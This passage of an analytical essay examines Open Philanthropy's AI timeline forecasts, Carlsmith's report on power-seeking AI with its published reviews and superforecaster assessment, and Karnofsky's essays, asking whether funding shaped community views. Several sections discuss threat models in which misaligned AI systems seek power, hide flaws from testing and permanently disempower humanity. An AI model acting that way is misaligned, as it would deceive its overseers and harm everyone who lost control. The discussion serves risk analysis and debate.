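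The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model was an elaborate way of assuming that computers would keep getting cheaper. After enough decades of falling prices, anyone can afford almost any amount of computing. Nostalgebraist added in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress was also weak. Cotra had acknowledged that she had done very little research on it and had spent less time on it than on any other main component.

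### How the forecast has fared

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet say whether 2050 was a bad median. But Cotra changed her own mind within two years. Cotra (2022), in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median to 2040 and her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She worked out what this implied about the evidence:

(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 3

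What she had seen and thought about since 2020 would have to be three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as it would be otherwise.

Her most important reason was that she had lowered the bar for what AI would need to do. She had pictured an AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, including scientific research. She now thought that automating most of the work of AI development would be enough, because the resulting systems would speed up everything else. If human researchers needed ten years to build an AI scientist, and AI systems that did development work made them ten times faster, they would need only one. Writing and testing code also gives quick feedback, which made short horizons more plausible. She also added an anchor for a language model simply scaled up to the size of a brain.

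She also found that her 2020 figure for FLOP per dollar was too low by a factor of nearly ten, because newer chips were better, large companies paid less than the rental price, and developers used their hardware more efficiently than she had assumed. In the worked example, a factor of ten changes the forecast by less than three years, so this error explains only a small part of the ten-year revision.

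A reader of the update asked about another number, Cotra's assumption that algorithms would take about 2.5 years to become twice as efficient. The reader had heard from Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, among others, that recent data suggested one year. This assumption turned out to be the more serious problem. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) examined the forecast using a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared the assumptions in Cotra's and Tom Davidson's models with Epoch's measurements.

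| | Expected growth per year | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Computing power and algorithms together | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices, which is impressive given how few people in 2020 expected today's data centres. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra estimated mainly from one paper on the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. That requirement had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019, halving every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because many researchers had worked directly on matching AlexNet's performance and nobody could yet work directly on transformative AI. Researchers later found that progress is much faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to improve, so her adjustment went in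 the wrong direction.

In the worked example, the date moves from 2048 to about 2030 if algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020 and the total grows 10.7 times a year from 2025, with the same medium-horizon anchor and starting point of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Crox got the same year when he put Epoch's numbers into the model that Davidson published in 2023. That model includes the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research, and Davidson's median with the older growth rates was 2043.

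| Inputs | Median year |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model | about 2090 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 2050 |
| Davidson, 2023 | 2043 |
| Cotra's personal estimate, 2022 | 2040 |
| Kokotajlo's inputs in Cotra's model | about 2030 |
| Epoch's measurements in Davidson's model, 2025 | 2030 |

The recalculated date assumes that growth of more than tenfold a year will last until 2030, although spending on that scale can't continue indefinitely, and it still relies on the brain to estimate how much computing power is required. Astral Codex Ten treated the new date's match with current opinion as encouraging, but much of that opinion came from people who had been discussing this model for years, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

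The retrospective rates the anchors more favorably than Yudkowsky did. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and using only the most plausible, a human brain with a horizon of hours or days, hardly changes the result. Yudkowsky expected a new method to make the calculation obsolete, and none has clearly done so. But he also argued that AI would arrive before 2050 whether deep learning succeeded quickly or researchers found something better, and revisions so far have moved the forecast earlier, in line with his view.

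Cotra's own view has also kept changing. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that by the early 2030s AI would probably be better than the best human experts at any task they can do remotely.

Outsiders could see Cotra's biggest error, which was to underestimate how fast algorithms would improve. Besides Nostalgebraist and the reader who asked about Sevilla's figure, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also thought the model understated the uncertainty because it used single values for growth rates instead of ranges. Even the superforecasters, who were much more conservative than Cotra about everything else, expected faster progress in algorithms than she did, though only for image classification. A grantee who took 2050 from the report without checking would have copied a number even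 though Cotra had flagged one of its main inputs as poorly researched.

### Which way the social pressure ran

A commenter on the Astral Codex Ten retrospective suspected that the error came from social pressure at Open Philanthropy, which had pushed the estimates towards later dates, perhaps without Cotra noticing. Several of the funder's reports seemed to the commenter to have similar problems, but the commenter admitted that the suspicion is worryingly hard to test. The written record would look the same whether an author made a number more cautious because caution is respectable or for the reasons Cotra gave.

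Cotra described pressures in both directions in her 2022 update. She had an incentive to revise slowly, because a large change would make her earlier view look unreasonable. But most of her friends and colleagues believed in short timelines, and for many of them that belief probably justified devoting their careers to AI risk. For two years, people had constantly told her that her timelines were too long, and almost nobody had told her that they were too short. Most economists and machine-learning researchers would have said so, and she noticed that she was less curious about their objections than she should have been.

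This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the community repeated the funder's number to please the funder. However, Cotra didn't say how many of her critics had grants, so most of the complaints may have come from people with no grant to lose. Her account does fit motivated reasoning about careers.

### Whom forum users said they deferred to

In October 2022, a forum user named Sam worried in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* that people were treating each other's timelines as independent evidence when most of those timelines came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". The post also announced a survey open to anyone on the effective altruism forum or LessWrong, and 91 people answered. They named the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines, in order, and could name themselves to show that they relied on their own view.

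Sam and another user, McCaffary, reported the results in *Deference on AI timelines* (2023). Respondents named Cotra and their own view each at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Paul Christiano came next, each with about twice as many mentions as anyone further down. The pattern stayed the same when the organisers gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third.

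The organisers also grouped people whose views rest on similar arguments. Their "Open Philanthropy cluster" contained Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report. Since Cotra alone had at least twice as many mentions as Kokotajlo or Yudkowsky, the cluster was well ahead of either of them. The organisers said the name wasn't meant to make a substantive claim. It could mislead, because although Christiano had advised the funder, people may have trusted him for his own research.

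Whether someone voted for Cotra or for "my own view" doesn't reliably show whether they deferred or were persuaded. Sam's announcement gave examples of people who report their timelines clearly. One of them has put her own numbers into the biological anchors model after half an hour's thought, has a median of 2030, and doesn't know whether she accepts all the assumptions. She could fairly name Cotra, whose framework she trusts, or herself, since she chose the numbers. Kokotajlo could also have given either answer. The organisers acknowledged that respondents probably drew the line between the two answers in different places.

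Respondents also had a reason to overstate how independent their views were. One commenter on the results suspected that people were more willing to answer if they had a view of their own, because having one is admired. Another thought that this pressure would affect even an anonymous survey, since people don't like to admit to themselves that they have no independent view. If so, the survey measured whom people say they defer to, which may differ from whom they actually defer to.

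A commenter on Sam's announcement described a subtler problem. When someone you respect says that AI is a certain number of years away and gives technical reasons, you may think the reasons convinced you when you actually deferred to the person. The reasons you hear are usually selected too, because someone who believes in a date is unlikely to offer the best arguments against it. You would honestly report that your view was independent, so asking whom you defer to would not reveal the mistake.

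The organisers didn't ask who paid the respondents, which is the biggest gap for settling the dispute about money. Some of the 91 may have had grants from Open Philanthropy or hoped for one, and others may have had no connection with it. Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky ranked high, which fits the former CHAI researcher's point that a reputation can attract deference without a grant budget. That point doesn't explain why Cotra was so far ahead of them. She worked for the main funder, but she had also written the longest and most detailed forecast, which is a good reason to defer to her and a better one than her employer.

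One reply is slight evidence of how grantees behaved. A commenter from Epoch AI, which the funder was probably already supporting at the time, said people there gave less weight to Cotra than the respondents did, and more to Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and Samotsvety, a group of forecasters. Two more questions would have shown whether each of the 91 people had ever applied for a grant, and whether they had read the report before or after they first applied.

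## The report on power-seeking AI and its commissioned reviews

Cotra's report was about when transformative AI will arrive. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith wrote Open Philanthropy's main report on how likely advanced AI is to lead to catastrophe, and the funder asked outsiders to review it. Twelve reviewers let Carlsmith publish their comments, and most gave a probability for each step of his argument. The reviews show what close readers thought of the funder's reasoning, including some who worked for organisations it had funded.

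### Six premises and a product

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considered what he called APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to predict what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith split the danger into six claims about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

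| Premise | Claim | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures | Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
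| Disempowerment | This goes on until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The loss destroys most of the future's potential value | 95% | 5.1% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Carlsmith based his Timelines estimate partly on "recent investigations at Open Philanthropy", so a reader who took the 5% on trust was also trusting the funder's other reports. He told readers who disagreed to substitute their own forecast.

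Carlsmith was least sure how to think about Alignment difficulty. Developers train a system until it scores well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding the objectives it ends up with, so it may score well for the wrong reasons. But a dangerous system also has to look safe enough for someone to use it. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many problems unless systems actively hid them, and he wasn't sure how often they would. He gave Disempowerment a lower probability than High-impact failures because it is a much more severe outcome. The $1 trillion in damage that counts as a high-impact failure is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost.

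He called the total highly unstable. It ranged from about 0.1% to about 40% when he used low and high estimates for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also warned that he talked about AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues, who were "*heavily* selected" for being worried about it, as he was. He expected this to distort his judgement in ways he couldn't fully correct. In May 2022, he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he didn't give his reasons.

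### How Open Philanthropy got its reviews

Open Philanthropy approached a few reviewers because their well-developed views were more pessimistic or more optimistic than the report's, and it wanted their best objections. It asked others in order to see how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. It also told the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford, that it would welcome reviews from people there.

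According to the instructions at the top of several reviews, including Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), reviewers were to read the report, answer questions about each premise, and email the answers to a member of Open Philanthropy's staff. The staff planned to share the answers with Carlsmith by default, but a reviewer could send private remarks separately. A reviewer could therefore keep a criticism from Carlsmith but not from the funder, so all of the reviewers were under what Kelman calls surveillance.

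The instructions don't mention publication. In *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith (2021) published ten reviews with his replies that December, after the reviewers gave permission. He added Eli Lifland's in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to publish it in this format, so outsiders don't know whether it was favourable.

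Neither the instructions nor Carlsmith's post mentions a fee, and the grants database can't settle whether there was one. When Open Philanthropy announced a later review of the same report, it said it doesn't usually publish its agreements with contractors.

The table gives each reviewer's total probability of catastrophe by 2070. If an organisation is listed after a name, the reviewer worked there in 2021 and Open Philanthropy had funded it.

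| Reviewer | Total | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad (Global Priorities Institute) | 0.00002% | Wanted more argument that AI would seek power; doubted that humans would lose it permanently |
| Anonymous academic computer scientist | below 0.001% | Thought human misuse of AI might give early warning |
| Ben Garfinkel (Future of Humanity Institute) | 0.4% | Expected AI later; thought it might be easy to train systems not to seek power |
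| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | Expected AI later; thought society could stop a rogue system |
| David Wallace | 2% | Expected AI later; thought that building such systems would require understanding their goals |
| Anonymous software engineer on an AI research team | 2% | Expected early warnings to prevent large failures |
| Christian Tarsney (Global Priorities Institute) | 3.5% | Somewhat more hopeful about avoiding large failures |
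| Neel Nanda | 9% | Wanted more on timelines and on decision-makers' biases |
| Ben Levinstein | 12% | Wanted more on people handing AI power voluntarily |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | Thought the report underrated the problem of having many developers |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | Expected AI around 2030; thought warnings might never come |
| Nate Soares (MIRI) | above 77% | Expected AI sooner and an incompetent response |

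The median total is 2.75%, about half of Carlsmith's own estimate, and the highest is nearly four million times the lowest. In seven of the ten reviews Carlsmith published in 2021, the total was below 5%. When he raised his estimate above 10% in May 2022, he moved away from most of his reviewers. He may have found the pessimists' arguments better or been reacting to progress in AI.

### The objections behind the extremes

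Thorstad, a philosopher, put Timelines at 75%, higher than Carlsmith did. Two other answers account for most of his tiny total, 0.1% for Alignment difficulty and 0.5% for Disempowerment. With Carlsmith's 40% in both places and Thorstad's own numbers everywhere else, the total would be 0.7%. He wanted a positive argument for *instrumental convergence*, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. (Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also challenges attempts to support it mathematically.)

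The second-lowest total is less reliable because the computer scientist's answer on Timelines could mean 99% or 0.99%, and they may also have misread the Catastrophe premise.

Garfinkel (2021), in his own *Alignment report reviewer questions*, also found instrumental convergence the least convincing part. He pointed out that large networks of people and machines, not individuals, do most engineering. If a collection of separate AI systems takes over this work, the behavior of a single neural network may be a poor guide to the danger. Carlsmith replied that he wasn't sure either, and that treating Google as a very large human being would also lead to bad predictions.

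Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's numbers for Incentives, Alignment difficulty and High-impact failures, but he thought society would correct a failure before it became a takeover. Countries and companies already pursue goals that conflict with everyone else's, he argued, and competition keeps them in check. A rogue AI would face rival AI systems, and governments could cut off its supply of computer chips. He also thought people would fight hard against an AI with terrible goals and would probably win, so any AI that did take over would likely have goals fairly close to ours. He therefore put Catastrophe at 50% instead of 95%.

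Carlsmith answered that competition among AI systems might not help humans. Humans compete with one another, and no single person has taken over the world, but chimpanzees have still lost control of their future. Aschenbrenner's argument requires people and the tools they control to stay competitive with misaligned AI. Carlsmith thought they might not, particularly if nobody had learned how to build advanced systems that were both safe and capable.

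Soares, who ran MIRI, thought Carlsmith was far too hopeful about correction. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he argued that few systems would be able to do $1 trillion of damage but unable to kill everyone, so the world would probably never get its warning. He also expected society to waste any warning it did get. Covid-19 had been a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, he wrote, and governments still hadn't banned risky research on making viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong public reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents. He also said he had been thinking of revising his Disempowerment number, because a world that suffers the damage is more likely to be one that loses control completely. That change would have raised his total, which he did raise a few months later.

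Both optimists and pessimists criticized Carlsmith's view of how people would respond to a dangerous system. That view is an assumption about politics and institutions as much as about AI.

### Whether six steps push the total down

Soares also objected to the method. If a writer splits a claim into *n* steps and tries to look reasonably uncertain about each one, the probabilities stay near 50% and their product ends up near 1/2ⁿ, whatever the claim is. This mistake is known as the multiple-stage fallacy. Three steps give 12.5% and six give about 1.6%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps.

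Multiplying the premises' probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier premises are true. Those probabilities are hard to choose because premises often share a cause. Suppose the world is equally likely to be good or bad at handling new technology, and each of six accidents has a 10% chance of happening if it is good and a 90% chance if it is bad. Each accident alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But the true chance of all six is about 27%, nearly all of it from the case where the world is bad at handling new technology. Once one accident has happened, the world is probably bad at handling it, so the chance of a second rises to 82%, and someone who still uses 50% is ignoring the evidence from the first.

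Carlsmith had anticipated the objection in his report and noted that stating an argument in fewer premises can hide how many things it requires. As a check, he included a three-premise version, which also gave about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%). If the number of premises had been driving the result, halving it should have raised the estimate. The check is weak, though, because by then he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

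In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argued that some claims do require many separate things to happen. For example, someone who predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you should have to multiply the probabilities of those events. He thought that even the simplest case for AI catastrophe requires AI to arrive, alignment to be a problem, and people to fail to solve it. He suggested that when several premises share a cause, the cause should be made a premise too.

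Soares had also multiplied probabilities to estimate humanity's chance of survival. He suggested that humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without one of these, so the calculation would count too few ways of surviving. Pessimists make the same complaint about Carlsmith's six premises, which he admitted give only a lower bound on the risk because a catastrophe could happen without all of them being true.

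Several people gave both a direct estimate and six separate probabilities, which gives some idea of how much the number of steps might lower the result. Soares's six numbers multiply to 69%, against the 77% from his three-premise version, and he thought even that was too low. Kokotajlo's multiply to 44%, against the 65% he gave directly. Garfinkel was surprised that his came to only 0.4%, since he would have guessed closer to 2%, and he accepted that the number of steps might have lowered it. The multiplied totals are all lower, as Soares predicted, though a direct estimate can also include catastrophes that break one of the premises. But the differences are much too small to explain the disagreement among reviewers, since even five times Garfinkel's total would be a small fraction of Soares's.

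One reader with forecasting experience defended the method of breaking the question into steps. He wrote that good forecasters often do this because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. The method helps with ordinary political questions, but nobody knows whether it helps with a question that has no past cases.

### Reviewers whose employers had grants

At least four reviewers worked in 2021 for organisations that had received multi-year grants from Open Philanthropy. If this funding made people more likely to agree with the funder's staff, these four should have given estimates close to Carlsmith's 5%. Only Tarsney did, at 3.5%. Garfinkel's estimate was less than a tenth of Carlsmith's, Thorstad's was the lowest of all twelve reviewers', and Soares's was the highest. The median for the four is about 2%, while the median for the other eight is 5.5%, which is closer to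 Carlsmith's estimate.

Yudkowsky recalls that the funder's staff told MIRI to address the premises of Carlsmith's report if it wanted money. Soares addressed them in writing, under his own name, and his overall probability estimate was about 15 times higher than Carlsmith's.

Twelve reviewers are too few to prove much, and Open Philanthropy had invited some of them because they disagreed, which partly explains the wide spread of views. It had also asked for objections, so even a reviewer who wanted to please it would have sent some. Some of the eight may have had personal grants or unpublished contracts, or may have hoped for a job there. The reviews do show that a few people at funded organisations told the funder plainly that its report was badly wrong, in one direction or the other.

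The two anonymous reviewers both gave estimates below 5%. That would fit people being more sceptical in private than in public, but the reviewers were anonymous only to the public. Both also had technical jobs, which could explain their scepticism too.

Garfinkel's review is also one of the few pieces of direct evidence that the funder's arguments changed minds. He wrote that Carlsmith's discussion of why people might use an AI system they know to be misaligned changed his views the most. Other points might have changed his views more if he hadn't already met them in earlier drafts and in conversations with Carlsmith, who thanks both him and Soares in the report for their input. Garfinkel adopted part of the argument and rejected another part, and his overall estimate was far below Carlsmith's. By Kelman's standard he was persuaded of the part he adopted, though a comparison of their overall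 estimates alone wouldn't show this.

### The superforecasters' answer

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started a larger review. When FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over and paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, $231,000 to have superforecasters assess the report and make some additional forecasts. Twenty-one of them filled in a survey very similar to the earlier one, with an extra question about the multiple-stage fallacy. They worked alone at first, then challenged one another's answers on a shared platform and made their final forecasts in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares their medians with Carlsmith's original numbers.

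| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Carlsmith's running product | Superforecasters' running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

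Their direct estimate for the whole argument was 1%, five times the product of their medians. Direct estimates were also higher than the products in the earlier reviews, though a product of medians needn't match any one person's view.

The superforecasters thought it twice as likely as Carlsmith did that developers would both have strong reasons to build APS systems and find safe ones much harder to build. But they put the chance that $1 trillion of damage would lead to a complete loss of human control at 5%, while he put it at 40%. Like Aschenbrenner, they expected people to regain control.

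The superforecasters had less of a stake in the conclusion than anyone with a career in AI safety, so their answers are a useful check on motivated reasoning. They accepted the technical half of the report more readily than its author did and rejected most of the rest. So grantees could have found the technical half convincing without any financial interest in it, but a grantee who gave the whole argument a probability of 5% or more was more convinced than most of the superforecasters. The comparison is imperfect because the superforecasters gave their final answers six months after ChatGPT came out, which may have raised their Timelines estimate, and because one commenter thought some of them might be effective altruists.

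They were also working for a company that the funder was paying and had hired before, in March 2020. If the contract pressured them to agree with the funder's own analyst, they disagreed anyway. Even a 1% probability could justify the funder's spending on AI, which according to Berger didn't originally depend on a high probability. A person could therefore share Open Philanthropy's priorities while rejecting Carlsmith's number.

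Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat. The superforecasters' written arguments hadn't moved him much, and he wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on questions decades away, where they have little record. He had also already allowed for many thoughtful people worrying less than he does. He was especially reluctant to defer on Catastrophe, where their 40% seemed to him more an ethical judgement than a forecast. Some experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament likewise kept disagreeing with superforecasters after long discussion.

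The reason based on their arguments is weaker than it looks, as he partly acknowledged. Superforecasters may succeed because of how they weigh widely known considerations, and that skill wouldn't show up in a written argument. He also saw that if their agreement would have made him more confident, then to be consistent, he had to let their disagreement make him at least slightly less confident. The gap was also wider than the table shows, because by 2022 he had put his own estimate above 10%.

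### Readers the funder did not ask

Open Philanthropy published detailed criticism of one of its central reports by a dozen people, some of whom concluded that the danger was negligible. This is good evidence that it published its reasons along with the best objections it could find, but weaker evidence that people could disagree without being penalised, because criticism is safest when it is invited. Finding out whether the criticism harmed anyone would require comparing how Thorstad's and Soares's employers fared in later grant rounds with how similar organisations fared.

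The reviewers also read the report at the funder's request and answered questions about every premise. Nobody asked ordinary grantees the same questions, so an outsider could not have told whether a grantee had worked through all six premises or had absorbed the 5% from colleagues.

One reader of the published reviews was surprised that so few of the reviewers were mainstream machine-learning researchers. Carlsmith replied that he would definitely like to see more reviews from such researchers, but that learning how they in particular would react hadn't been a priority. That choice makes sense for the premises about incentives and institutions, where AI researchers have no special authority. It is harder to defend for Alignment difficulty, a premise that depends on what training does to a system's goals and on which the reviewers' answers ranged from 0.1% to 80% or more.

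The omission also repeats a weakness from 2016, when Karnofsky relied mostly on friends and couldn't find a systematic argument for Andrew Ng's position. Five years later, Open Philanthropy had a questionnaire in which a sceptic could give a probability and a reason for each premise of the case. Sending it to twenty researchers who shared Ng's opinion might have produced the argument Karnofsky looked for, or shown that they didn't have one.

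## The “most important century” essays by the funder's co-founder

Carlsmith's reviewers read his report because the funder asked them to. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky tried to bring the same research to people who hadn't been asked to read it, through a series of essays on his personal blog, Cold Takes. He posted a roadmap to the "most important century" series on 30 June (Karnofsky 2021) and later offered the essays as a podcast, a PDF and a 99-cent Kindle book. A LessWrong moderator who reposted the roadmap thought the series might be the most compelling case yet written that we live in an exceptionally important time.

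### From economic growth to AI

Karnofsky summarised the argument in *The "most important century" blog post series* on Cold Takes. He thinks this century could be the most important in human history, because AI may soon speed up science and technology so much that people alive today will shape a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy. The table lists each step of the argument with the research Open Philanthropy's staff did on the same question.

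| Step | Staff research on the question |
|---|---|
| We live in a brief and unusual period | None needed; the step uses the history of economic growth |
| Advanced technology could produce a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation, which might be wonderful or terrible | None; Karnofsky imagines conscious people made of software |
| AI that automates research could bring that future within decades | Davidson on explosive economic growth |
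| Someone will probably build such AI this century | Cotra on biological anchors, Davidson on the record of other technologies, Carlsmith on the brain's computing power |
| People alive now could affect the outcome, but they aren't ready | None; this is Karnofsky's own judgement |

Karnofsky first argues that growth can't continue at the present rate for long. An economy that grows by 2% a year for 10,000 years becomes about 10⁸⁶ times larger, and he points out that the galaxy doesn't have enough atoms to sustain that. He adds that even if people don't begin to settle the galaxy for another 100,000 years, we still live in the brief period in the galaxy's history when it goes from nearly lifeless to populated.

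For the third step, he describes a feedback loop. Suppose eight people have eight units of food and one idea each, and every idea raises the food supply by half. They end up with 8 × 1.5⁸ ≈ 205 units, enough to feed 205 people, who will have 205 ideas. Each round therefore multiplies the food by more than the last one did. Karnofsky thinks most of economic history worked like this until population growth levelled off a couple of hundred years ago. In the example, eight richer people would then share the 205 units and have only eight more ideas, so each round would multiply the food by the same factor of about 26. AI could restart the acceleration, because a richer world could pay for more AI systems, which would have more ideas. (The example treats every idea as equally easy to find. If ideas get harder to find, the acceleration is weaker.)

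The third and fourth steps, which the funder's staff had researched, give grant-makers a reason to hurry. Without them, the series would be about a remote future. Karnofsky wrote that the staff's work, along with years of discussion with effective altruists, had convinced him. He claimed almost no originality, and said a huge amount of his thinking came from Carl Shulman, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. But the staff worked for him, and he made his 2016 estimate before most of their reports came out. Readers could at least find objections to the third step, because Davidson's report links to reviews by economists, some of them sceptical, with his replies.

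### Karnofsky's probabilities, then and now

In the series, Karnofsky gave a probability for each of three dates. He also said how far someone else's estimate could differ from his before he would find their reasoning hard to understand.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability, 2021 | Estimates he could follow |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
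| 2100 | two in three | one in three to 80–90% |

He quoted these numbers in December 2025, in his reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, and said they also broadly described his views for several years before 2021. His probability for 2036 had since risen above 50%, and he thought AI would probably arrive by about 2031. In 2021 he had said he would struggle to understand such a view. Going from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds by nine, three times the change that Cotra reported in 2022. The true change may be smaller, because "at least 10%" only sets a minimum.

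Karnofsky accepted that his old timelines might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was. He knew of very few people who had disagreed with him at the time and made equally specific claims that now look more correct. Many had been confident that AI was further away, and some of those with shorter timelines had been too confident in the other direction. He did say that Daniel Kokotajlo had been more right than he was in one exchange. Kokotajlo's median was about 2030, which had put him outside the range that Karnofsky could follow.

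The new number isn't settled either. Another commenter in the thread still had a median of around 2045, using the definition of transformative AI in Cotra's report. In 2022, Karnofsky had given a wide range for the chance of an AI takeover, but he now thought its upper end should be lower, perhaps about 50%. To keep agreeing with him, a grantee would have had to become more worried about how soon transformative AI would arrive and somewhat less worried about a takeover.

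### An essayist who oversaw grants

Open Philanthropy's newsletter lists Holden Karnofsky's posts there as chief executive, co-chief executive and finally director of AI strategy. He helped run the organisation until July 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, and by his own account he oversaw its work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022. So he was in charge of the money when he published the essays' argument.

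Open Philanthropy later described the blog, Cold Takes, as something its co-founder did outside his job, though it also included the series in its 2024 list of key writings on AI. The blog's *About (+highlights)* page says that all opinions are his, but this wording dates from after he left Open Philanthropy. In the summary of the series, however, he introduces himself as a co-founder of Open Philanthropy and credits its research.

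One can see publishing these essays as the best way for a powerful funder to behave. If the person who oversees the grants publishes his reasons, anyone can object to them, and applicants don't have to guess his preferences from gossip and past grants. But an applicant who wanted money and didn't care about the truth could also have learned from the essays what he believed and written an application to match.

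Karnofsky's stated aims fit persuasion better than pressure. In the Effective Altruism Forum version of *The Most Important Century*, he wrote that the possibility that this century is the most important got too little attention and investment, "particularly from people whose goal is to make the world better". He wanted either to change that or to get more criticism and perhaps change his mind. His intended audience was much wider than his grantees, but it included nearly everyone who would apply to Open Philanthropy for AI safety money. He was therefore openly giving future applicants reasons to agree with him.

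An insincere applicant could have learned from the essays what Karnofsky believed about AI timelines, but not which projects he wanted to fund. He told readers who were convinced not to rush into doing something. He advised them to take whatever actions looked good on almost any view, and otherwise to put themselves in a position to act later.

His ranges are harder to interpret. Readers could see from them that the overseer of the grants would find a 30% chance of transformative AI by 2036 reasonable, but would be puzzled by an estimate of 5% or 60%. He may have meant the ranges as an invitation to explain, and saying that he couldn't follow a view is very different from refusing to fund it. An applicant who put the chance at 5% might still have decided not to mention that estimate.

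Open Philanthropy later paid people to disagree with it. Its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest included a prize worth $75,000. In the LessWrong thread, Yudkowsky complained that all the money had gone to essays arguing for longer timelines and lower risk. If he is right about the winners, people less worried than the funder could win money by saying so, which fits poorly with the theory that it paid people to be afraid. A commenter replied that Open Philanthropy wouldn't have run the contest if FTX hadn't started one and then collapsed, and had the impression that its staff weren't excited by the entries. If the commenter is right, the contest is weaker evidence that the funder wanted criticism.

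### Who finishes a long argument

*The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky's most important century*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Karnofsky never defined a century's importance in a way that allows two centuries to be compared. Without such a definition, critics can't tell what would refute his arguments or explain precisely why they fail. This is a fair objection to the claim that this century is the most important, but it is much weaker against the probabilities in the table, which have dates attached and are the part of his outlook that grantees are supposed to share.

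The critique also cites a blog post by Philip Trammell about claims that rest on a long series of fuzzy inferences, each plausible by itself. Readers who reject one inference may stop there, leaving only those who agree to reach the conclusion. Suppose 1,000 people start a five-step argument, each step convinces 80% of those who reach it, and the rest stop reading. About 330 people (0.8⁵, or 33%) finish, and all of them agree with the conclusion. If those 330 apply for grants, the applicants will be unanimous and able to give reasons, although two-thirds of the original readers rejected the argument. The applicants were persuaded, but their unanimity is only weak evidence that the argument is good.

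### What people said had drawn them in

Open Philanthropy had tried to find out what brings people into this work. Between September and November 2020, it surveyed people who were doing or considering what it called longtermist priority work, meaning work on the long-term future that its staff considered important. Much of that work was on AI. Eli Rose, who worked on grants for the funder, ran the survey with his colleague Claire Zabel.

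Of the 242 people invited to take the survey, 217 replied (about 90%). The funder's advisers had recommended most of those invited as likely to have especially valuable careers. As a guide, an adviser was supposed to be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person in the field. The survey probably took about three hours, and the funder offered $200 for completing it. Respondents first listed, without prompting, whatever had most increased the good they expected to do, and then rated 34 named organisations, writings and meeting places.

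Rose reported in *Introduction & Takeaways* that organisations received 60–70% of the credit given to the 34 items, books and other writings 20–30%, and local groups and discussion sites 10–20%. On a measure that also counted conversations with particular people, organisations received roughly 40%, those people 30%, writings 15% and groups 10%. The writers who did best across several measures were Nick Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. The most influential organisations included 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute. Respondents first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at age 20 on average.

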